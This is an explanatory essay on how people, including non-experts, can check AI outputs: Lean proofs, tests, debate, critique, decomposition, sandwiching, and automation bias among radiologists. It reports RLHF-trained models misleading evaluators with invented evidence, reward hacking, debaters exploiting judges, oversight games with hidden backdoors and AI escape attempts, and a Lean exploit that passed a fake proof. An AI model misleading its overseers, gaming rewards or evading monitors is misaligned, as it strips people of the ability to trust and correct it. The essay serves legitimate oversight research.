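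Lean, like other software, has bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm exploited an inconsistency between two parts of Lean to get a nonsensical proof of a few lines marked as correct. The fake was easy to expose because Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and this list included an extra one, in effect that Lean's compiler can be trusted as well as its kernel. An overseer needs training to know to ask for the list, but doesn't need to know number theory.

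A specialist therefore still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended result, but this involves much less reading and takes far less time than checking the proof. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, though its bound was slightly weaker than the paper's.

### Solved but not understood

Many mathematicians think that knowing a theorem is true is not enough. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving them is only a means to the real goal of understanding.

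In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls an episode from his first term as a graduate student that illustrates the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. His adviser asked him to read a difficult new proof, and he spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result properly only years later, when he helped write a different proof.

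Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published on the site Proofs and Prompts. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. No single mathematician could fully absorb the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and it may likewise take many people to interpret what an AI system produces.

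The objection matters less for oversight than for mathematics. An overseer who has to decide whether a theorem is true can rely on Lean and a correct statement of the theorem without understanding the proof. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the same site by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That seems right, but mathematicians have long relied on authority for proofs they haven't read. Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted their authors and other readers.

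Understanding matters more when the overseer has to decide what to do with the result. A proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false might suggest that hard scheduling problems will soon become easy, and nothing in the Lean certificate corrects that impression. Szeider found the enormous threshold by working through the algorithm's parameters, which the paper had not done. The paper was hard to read. The Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) quotes Impagliazzo calling the first version he received "completely unreadable". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives a separate refutation, carries a label stating that humans understand "some parts" of it.

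People also need to understand the field to write the next specification. If mathematicians stopped learning what the objects in a new theory are for, they could still check proofs in Lean, but they would be less likely to notice a wrong definition.

### Tests, outcomes and citations

Few fields have anything as strong as Lean, but most have some check that is easier than doing the work again.

Programmers test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Anyone can see whether a test has passed. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. The bug that Trail of Bits exploited appeared only when a Lean program tried to extract a piece of text at a position astronomically far past the text's end. Lean's logical definition correctly returned nothing, but the compiled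 code returned the whole text. An ordinary test would use positions inside the text or just past its end, where the definition and the compiled code agree. The bug was present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Tests can also contain the same mistake as the program. If an AI system misunderstands a request and then writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Developers who accept code because it passes its tests are therefore trusting whoever chose the tests.

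A hospital can judge an AI system by what happens to patients. For example, someone who can't read a mammogram can still compare the results of screening with and without AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

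Readers do need some medical knowledge to see what the numbers leave out. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm, and treating those hurts patients without helping them. A better measure is the rate of cancers found between screenings, since these are often ones that the screening missed. That rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial showed only that the AI group's rate was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers treated.

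Outcomes can also reveal problems that doctors miss when they look at one case at a time. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it rated the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A hospital can use outcome data to decide whether to stop using a system, but the data arrive too late to help a doctor identify which of today's predictions is wrong.

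Citations are easier to check, at least when the problem is an invented book like the one in the Deloitte report. But a real source can still be unreliable. Weikuan Gu and his team asked ChatGPT (using the older model GPT-4o) questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. An overseer could catch this by following the link and looking for a retraction notice, but only once the notice exists. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports on a 2025 paper that other work had cited hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it. Before the retraction, an overseer who looked it up would have found a real journal paper supporting the claim that ChatGPT boosts learning. They would have needed knowledge of research methods to see that its findings were unreliable.

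### When checking means doing the work again

Some outputs are no easier to check than to produce. A doctor who judges an AI system's diagnosis from a patient's notes has to work out which diseases fit the symptoms and what counts against each, just as they would when making a diagnosis. A later scan or blood test may settle the question, but the doctor has to decide which one to order. Methods such as debate are meant to break judgements like this into smaller steps that a less expert judge can check.

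In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half the physicians could use the language model GPT-4. Sánchez reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60), and that GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

If good diagnoses were as easy to recognise as 3-SAT solutions, the physicians with GPT-4 should have come much closer to 92%. But the trial didn't test why they fell short. They may have seen the right answers and rejected them, or they may have asked questions that didn't bring those answers out, in which case the result has little to do with checking.

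GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its score is out of date, and physicians may have become better at using such tools. Newer trials would help, but Sánchez's review, whose last search was in August 2026, includes no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez selected studies by judgement and did not aim to find them all, so others may exist.

In the same review, AI support did help doctors with narrower visual tasks. In one colonoscopy trial, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 55% of patients with AI support and 40% without it. One possible reason is that the system marks a spot and the doctor only has to judge what is there, like the students in Bilalić and colleagues' marked X-ray task.

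The table below ranks some tasks by how much knowledge of the field is needed to check them. The order is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured all of these tasks on one scale. A single document can belong in several rows. For example, a clerk could check that the books cited in a consultant's report exist, but only someone who knows the law could tell whether the report's conclusion follows from them.

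| Knowledge of the field needed | Output to check | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| None | A solution to a given 3-SAT formula; a reference to a book | Tests each condition; looks the book up |
| None, but some training with the tool | A Lean proof of a theorem already stated in Mathlib | Runs Lean, compares the statements and lists the assumptions |
| Enough to read the specification | A Lean proof that relies on new definitions; a hospital rota | Checks that the definitions or rules are the intended ones |
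| Enough to know what a check leaves out | Code that passes its tests; a screening programme with good results | Looks for untested cases or unmeasured harms |
| About as much as doing the task | A diagnosis from case notes; a contract that may lack an important clause | Works through the problem again |

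## Non-experts judging stronger models, alone and with AI help

When an output is hard to check, an overseer from outside the field has to rely on general knowledge, reasoning and what they can find by searching. GPQA, a science test published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, gives some idea of how well that works. Specialists wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts in the relevant field score about 65%. Skilled non-experts, who had or were studying for PhDs in other subjects, scored 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

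These non-experts were answering questions, and judging someone else's answer may be easier. The researchers also paid the writers extra for questions that non-experts got wrong, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary questions in these subjects. But half an hour with a search engine didn't replace years of study. The best AI systems now far outscore the specialists, so the specialists may need help judging them too.

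### What training on approval does

To train a language model on people's ratings, developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies the reward. RLHF can therefore reward wrong answers that convince the raters.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in two small language models. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about a long passage, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Another ten people, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

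| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they used a substitute that closely resembled how their evaluators judged. In all three cases, the share of outputs the evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share that were correct barely changed.

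The evaluators seem to have become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, rather than simply more lenient. In the programming task, approvals rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' mistakes by 14.4 points, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. More lenient evaluators would probably have accepted more of the correct programs too. The evaluators also weren't making less effort, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

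These evaluators could read and program, and mainly lacked time, but their mistakes help to explain why fluency is a particular problem for someone outside the field. Some signs of error can be spotted without knowing the subject. Before training, for example, the model began one argument by defending answer A and ended it by defending answer B, and many wrong programs failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included invented evidence that fitted the claim, and one evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

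When these general signs are no longer reliable, an expert can still notice a part of the brain that doesn't exist, but a non-expert has little else to judge by. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same problem in AI-generated research, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Fluency makes no difference to a proof checker such as Lean, but most outputs don't come with a formal proof.

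### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether non-experts can supervise a model with the right help. Researchers call it sandwiching because the model sits between non-experts, who are less capable than it at the task, and experts, who can reliably judge its work. The non-experts use some method of supervision to try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts then grade the result. A method works to the extent that non-experts using it do as well as experts would have.

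Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind in 2022 with a simple aid, a chat with the model. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects and questions about passages they had too little time to read. The model was unreliable, but people who could chat with it did better than either people alone or the model alone, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes.

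Sandwiching only works for tasks that some experts can grade. Researchers hope that a method that raises non-experts to an expert's level today will also help experts supervise systems that outperform them. No sandwiching experiment can confirm this directly, because nobody could grade those systems' results.

### Critique, decomposition and debate

In critique, an AI model looks for flaws in an output and the overseer checks whether they are real. The overseer can then check particular points instead of searching the whole output, much as the marker let students do in Bilalić and colleagues' X-ray experiment. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise. Models sometimes report flaws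 that don't exist, so the overseer still has to be able to tell which flaws are real.

Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. For example, somebody who hasn't read a long book can't judge a summary of it, but they can compare a summary of ten pages with those ten pages. Other people can do the same for the rest, and then somebody can check the final summary against the shorter ones without reading the whole book.

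In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge. Suppose the judge isn't a lawyer and has to decide whether a 40-page contract lets a customer cancel early. One system says it does and cites clause 14. The other replies that clause 14 applies only to business customers, as defined in clause 2, so the judge now has two clauses to read. Each system has an incentive to find the weakest point in the other's case, and the method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

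Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary AI use has the same structure, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

### Early experiments with debate

In one of the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for opposing answers to hard reading comprehension questions. The arguments didn't make people's judgements more accurate.

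Later experiments hid the passage from the judge and let only the debaters see it. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters, and their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many of the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

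That is a large gain, but these judges could read well. They lacked the passage, which the debaters supplied in pieces, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. By contrast, a psychology student looking at a mammogram has the whole image but can't interpret it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. But compared with judges who answered the question themselves, debate helped reliably only when the judge couldn't see the source text. On other tasks the results were mixed.

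Assigning sides at random also makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A model that people use for advice would presumably choose the right answer more often. When Kenton and colleagues let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after a consultancy.

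### Human judges and unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people without hiding any text. They chose 10 scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote 10 pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In a pair about aviation, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable.

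Judges first chose between two general claims about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers didn't plant beliefs, but aimed for groups in which about half the judges already believed the false claim. Each judge then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant for three rounds, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. In the aviation debate, the debater defending the false statement argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", and its opponent pointed to Concorde.

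Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The number of judges who changed their minds in each direction is more informative:

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 | 41 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
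| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The consultant was about equally persuasive whether or not it was arguing for the truth, and it left judges much more confident. Debate mostly moved judges toward the right answer. They abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, so they had not merely become unsure and started guessing, which can be enough to improve the accuracy of a group that starts below 50%.

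Still, 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. If 92 people guessed at random, there would be about a 9% chance that 53 or more were right. An overseer at this level would accept the false statement in more than four cases out of ten. Among judges who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after the debate, which is still worse than guessing. Among those who began with the true one, it rose from 62% to 70%.

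Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among all the judges who had read a debate on the statement, including those who then discussed it with others, 61% were right. Among the 28% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, though a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

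Combining judges' votes also helped. Carro and colleagues took judges who had read the same debate and grouped them into threes after the fact. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

Simple probability predicts an improvement from voting. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is higher than p if p is above one half and lower if p is below it. At 57.6%, it comes to about 61%. But voting can't correct a group whose members mostly lean the wrong way. With weighted votes, groups in which most members had started with the false general belief were right 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. Discussion didn't help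 in another condition, where 63.0% of judges were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking it over.

The questions were fairly simple factual ones, such as whether the first public exascale supercomputer appeared in 2022. A web search would probably have settled many of them if the instructions had allowed one. Answering them is therefore more like catching the invented book in the Deloitte report than making a diagnosis from case notes. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and had no domain experts verify them. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct some false beliefs in people who don't know a subject, but it provides little evidence about whether debate can replace the trained judgement of a radiologist or lawyer.

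### Whether the judge checks the critic

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often.

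All five large commercial models were more accurate before reading a debate than the human judges were after reading one. On these questions, an organisation would get more right answers by asking another AI model than by showing a debate to a layperson. The case for a human judge is that another model may share the first one's mistakes, and that somebody has to be able to check AI systems without already trusting them.

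Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their debates, a proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three of them, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with the proposer alone, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to accuracy on right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

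In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the failed pairings. In one of these, Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. The judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of them when it heard only from the proposer, but in only 16–31% when it also heard from a critic. With a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of settling it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models, so the cause could be something more general.

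One critique worked about as well as a full debate. Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict, so an organisation that wants a judgement on a single output could skip them.

All of these judges were AI models, but checking the critic's claims is probably just as important for human judges. Anyone who can run a program can check a critic's claim that it crashes when given an empty list, but a layperson told that a treatment is dangerous because of how two drugs interact may only be able to compare one confident statement with another. Critique and debate reduce how much a judge has to check, but how much less expertise the judge needs depends on what the remaining checks involve.

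Debate could also be useful for training models, with a judge's verdicts as the reward. Early results are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton's group in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. They also cite work from the same year in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with human approval.

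### Splitting the task up

People usually know more about what they want than about how to build it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used decomposition to get that knowledge from non-experts before a model started work. Their system helps a user specify a website by dividing the job into a tree of small decisions and asking the user to choose between options or rank them, one part at a time. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The system uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next, then writes a full requirements document.

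The score was the percentage of requirements in a target document that the result met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 36% with an ordinary chat to 55%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose only from 57% to 62%, and a coding tool using the same Claude model scored 60% without asking any questions.

An AI model played most of the non-expert users in this study, using the target document to guide its answers, and another AI model did most of the grading. Only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The method also helps only with the specification. A non-expert could use it to specify that nobody on a hospital rota should work two nights in a row, but would still need another way to check whether the finished software follows that rule.

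Other questions are too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use specialists who can each judge only a small part of a question. Suppose an AI system answers diagnosis questions with four options, each from a different branch of medicine. For each question, the researchers pick one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A cardiologist can often rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

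These rejections are enough to estimate how often the AI system is right. Take only the cases in which the specialist said no. If the system gave the right answer, it can't have chosen the option that the specialist rejected. If it gave one of the three wrong answers, there is a one-in-three chance that it chose the rejected one, because the researchers picked the specialist at random. So if the system chose the rejected option in 10% of cases, it must have been wrong in about 30% and right in about 70%. With K options, and with q as the share of cases in which the system avoided the rejected option, the formula is:

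accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

In the example, K is 4 and q is 0.9, which gives 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. Because a rejection contains less information than a full answer, the researchers need about 3.9 times as many rejections as full answers to get an equally precise estimate for a system that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions.

This method divides up expertise but doesn't replace it, because it needs a reliable specialist for every option. The list of options also has to contain the right answer. The method suits auditing better than reviewing individual outputs. A hospital could learn that its system is right 70% of the time, but a doctor with one patient can catch an error only if the specialist happens to reject the option the system chose.

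### Larger gaps in ability

An aid that works against today's models may fail against stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder as the overseen model becomes more capable relative to its overseer. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. In the first, the opponent hides a backdoor, or malicious flaw, in a program and the overseer inspects the code. In the second, the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer's control. The third is Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden culprit, and the fourth is debate.

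They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A player who is d points behind an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), so someone 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from a website where users vote on chatbot answers, and then worked out how skill at each game rose with it. For an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's, they estimated these success rates:

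| Game | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7% the judge did barely better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Stronger models were better judges of debates but weren't noticeably better at winning them, whichever answer they defended, so improving the judge should make debate more reliable. In the backdoor game, by contrast, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. This was mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

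The estimates already allow for what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, a way of narrowing the gap. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of failure grows with each one. Three independent steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only about 51% of the time.

No people took part, and the games were simplified, so we can't infer from the percentages how a human overseer would do. The size of the gap also doesn't explain everything. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than the commercial AI judges were, yet they gained more from debate. The human judges also had more to learn, since the AI judges already knew most of the answers.

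### When the parts still need an expert

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that existing methods can handle the hardest research questions. Their example is judging whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. If this question is split into smaller ones, someone still has to judge, for example, how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system, and experts may disagree about that. The original proposals for debate and decomposition assume that a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. If one part is too hard to judge, an error there can spoil the overall conclusion.

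Their reply to this objection is that splitting a question up is useful even when the parts are hard, as long as people can judge each part better than the whole. An expert who can't say whether an AI system is safe may have a fairly good idea of whether one experiment was well designed. How often this holds for AI safety research is an open question. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing it on tasks that are easy for experts to judge and hard for everyone else, as sandwiching does. But for the kind of question they have in mind, the reply applies mostly to experts, since a layperson may find the question about the experiment as hard as the original one.

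Putting the answers back together can also go wrong, even if each one is right on its own. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being mistaken. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 30%. Ten non-experts could each check one study and find nothing wrong with it. Somebody has to know the field well enough to notice that the studies share an assumption.

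## Why experts miss errors made by reliable machines

Experts can miss errors even when they know enough to spot them. A radiologist who would find a tumour when working alone may overlook it after an AI system has read the same scan and marked nothing. People tend to follow a machine's advice, they look less carefully when the machine is usually right, and they become slower to report errors as errors become rare.

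The effect of reminding experts to be sceptical depends on whether these tendencies lower their sensitivity or only shift their response criterion. Experts who have stopped looking closely no longer have the evidence to tell good outputs from bad, so a reminder will mostly produce more false alarms. But if they see the warning signs and are waiting for more before objecting, they could catch more errors just by objecting sooner.

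### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with a simulated system that they believed was a new AI. For each mammogram, the system suggested a rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

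| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | d′ for wrong suggestions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages that treats a wrong suggestion as the signal. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a right suggestion must have overruled it, so that counts as a false alarm. One who gave the right rating after a wrong suggestion caught the error. The true values could be higher, because the calculation misses any radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong rating.

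Inexperienced radiologists overruled about 20% of right suggestions and corrected about 20% of wrong ones, so they showed no clear sign of being able to tell the two apart. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions without overruling more right ones. Experience therefore seems to have made them better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, not just more willing to disagree. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, they gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

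Experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestion was right. If the system had been wrong on 1% of mammograms and the radiologists had responded in the same way, the inexperienced group would have rated about 79% of all mammograms correctly and the very experienced group about 82%. A hospital that compared its staff on overall accuracy would see little of what the experienced radiologists contribute, and might reasonably decide to hire cheaper readers.

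These figures don't predict error rates in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how well the same radiologists would have done alone, or how much the suggestions lowered their sensitivity.

Part of the effect may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. People who are unsure of an answer have good reason to give weight to a source that has been right so far, but they give its advice the same weight when it is wrong.

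### How far experience protects

Other experiments have found experts who resisted wrong advice completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. On half the scans, the system had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

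Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that these spots were harmless in 19 of 30 ratings. With AI, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI, despite the false alarms and the instruction to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the system. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the other two groups found nearly all of them either way. If a hospital took the system away from its junior staff to protect them from false alarms, it would lose those extra detections.

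Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. They could still tell an aneurysm from a harmless spot, but fear of a lawsuit would make them want more evidence before overruling the machine, however much they knew about aneurysms.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide among 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). The residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and chose what to do next. When the estimate was wrong, the share of right choices among early-stage residents fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. Among advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, it fell from 90.7% to 89.3%, which could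 easily be due to chance. For the malignant cases, the early-stage residents' score fell from 92% to 48%.

The advanced residents withstood wrong advice, while Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists often followed it. This may be because errors were frequent and easy to notice in the residents' study. Half of the risk estimates were wrong, and each wrong one was at least 33 percentage points away from the sound estimate for the same case. The cases were also written reports that already described the image, so a resident only had to notice that the estimate didn't fit the description. The advanced residents did notice, and their typical confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents.

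Experience seems to protect people best when a machine's error is blatant and they already have some reason to distrust the machine. This conclusion is tentative, because Kim and colleagues' groups had three readers each and the others had ten residents each. It also isn't very reassuring, because a system that developers have improved for years should make fewer blatant errors and give its users less reason to distrust it.

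### When the machine marks nothing

An expert can examine a false alarm and reject it, but when an AI system misses a tumour, the radiologist sees no mark on the screen to examine. Researchers who study automation call following wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine raised no alert an error of omission.

Errors of omission are closely related to complacency, which means paying too little attention to a task because a machine seems to be handling it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, and found that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as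 individuals, so adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Looking less carefully at a reliable machine's work is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a check takes five minutes and a missed error takes five hours to repair. Even if checking catches every error, it saves time only when more than one output in 60 is wrong. But if the missed error is a cancer, checking may be worthwhile even when it doesn't save time. Someone who has stopped checking also won't notice if the system gets worse.

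Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recorded where experts looked when an AI system missed something. They asked 10 readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial system. On the 14 cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. ("Sensitivity" here has its medical meaning, the share of cancers found, which corresponds to the hit rate and not to d′.)

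The same readers became better at dismissing false alarms. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the system had marked as suspicious, they correctly judged 39% normal, up from 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. With AI, only two did, although the system had marked three areas. It scored those areas 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers that nothing there was very suspicious.

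The fall in detection from 71% to 39% could reflect a change in the readers' criterion, their sensitivity (d′) or both. If a system marks most cancers, an unmarked mammogram is less likely to contain one, so it makes sense for readers to want stronger evidence before calling the patient back. But readers also fixed their eyes on fewer points when viewing the missed cancers, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47, which suggests that they gathered less evidence. That difference is small compared with the fall in detection, so the criterion probably changed too. Separating the two effects would require a good estimate of how often readers raised false alarms on unmarked normal mammograms, but Taib and colleagues' set contained only six of those.

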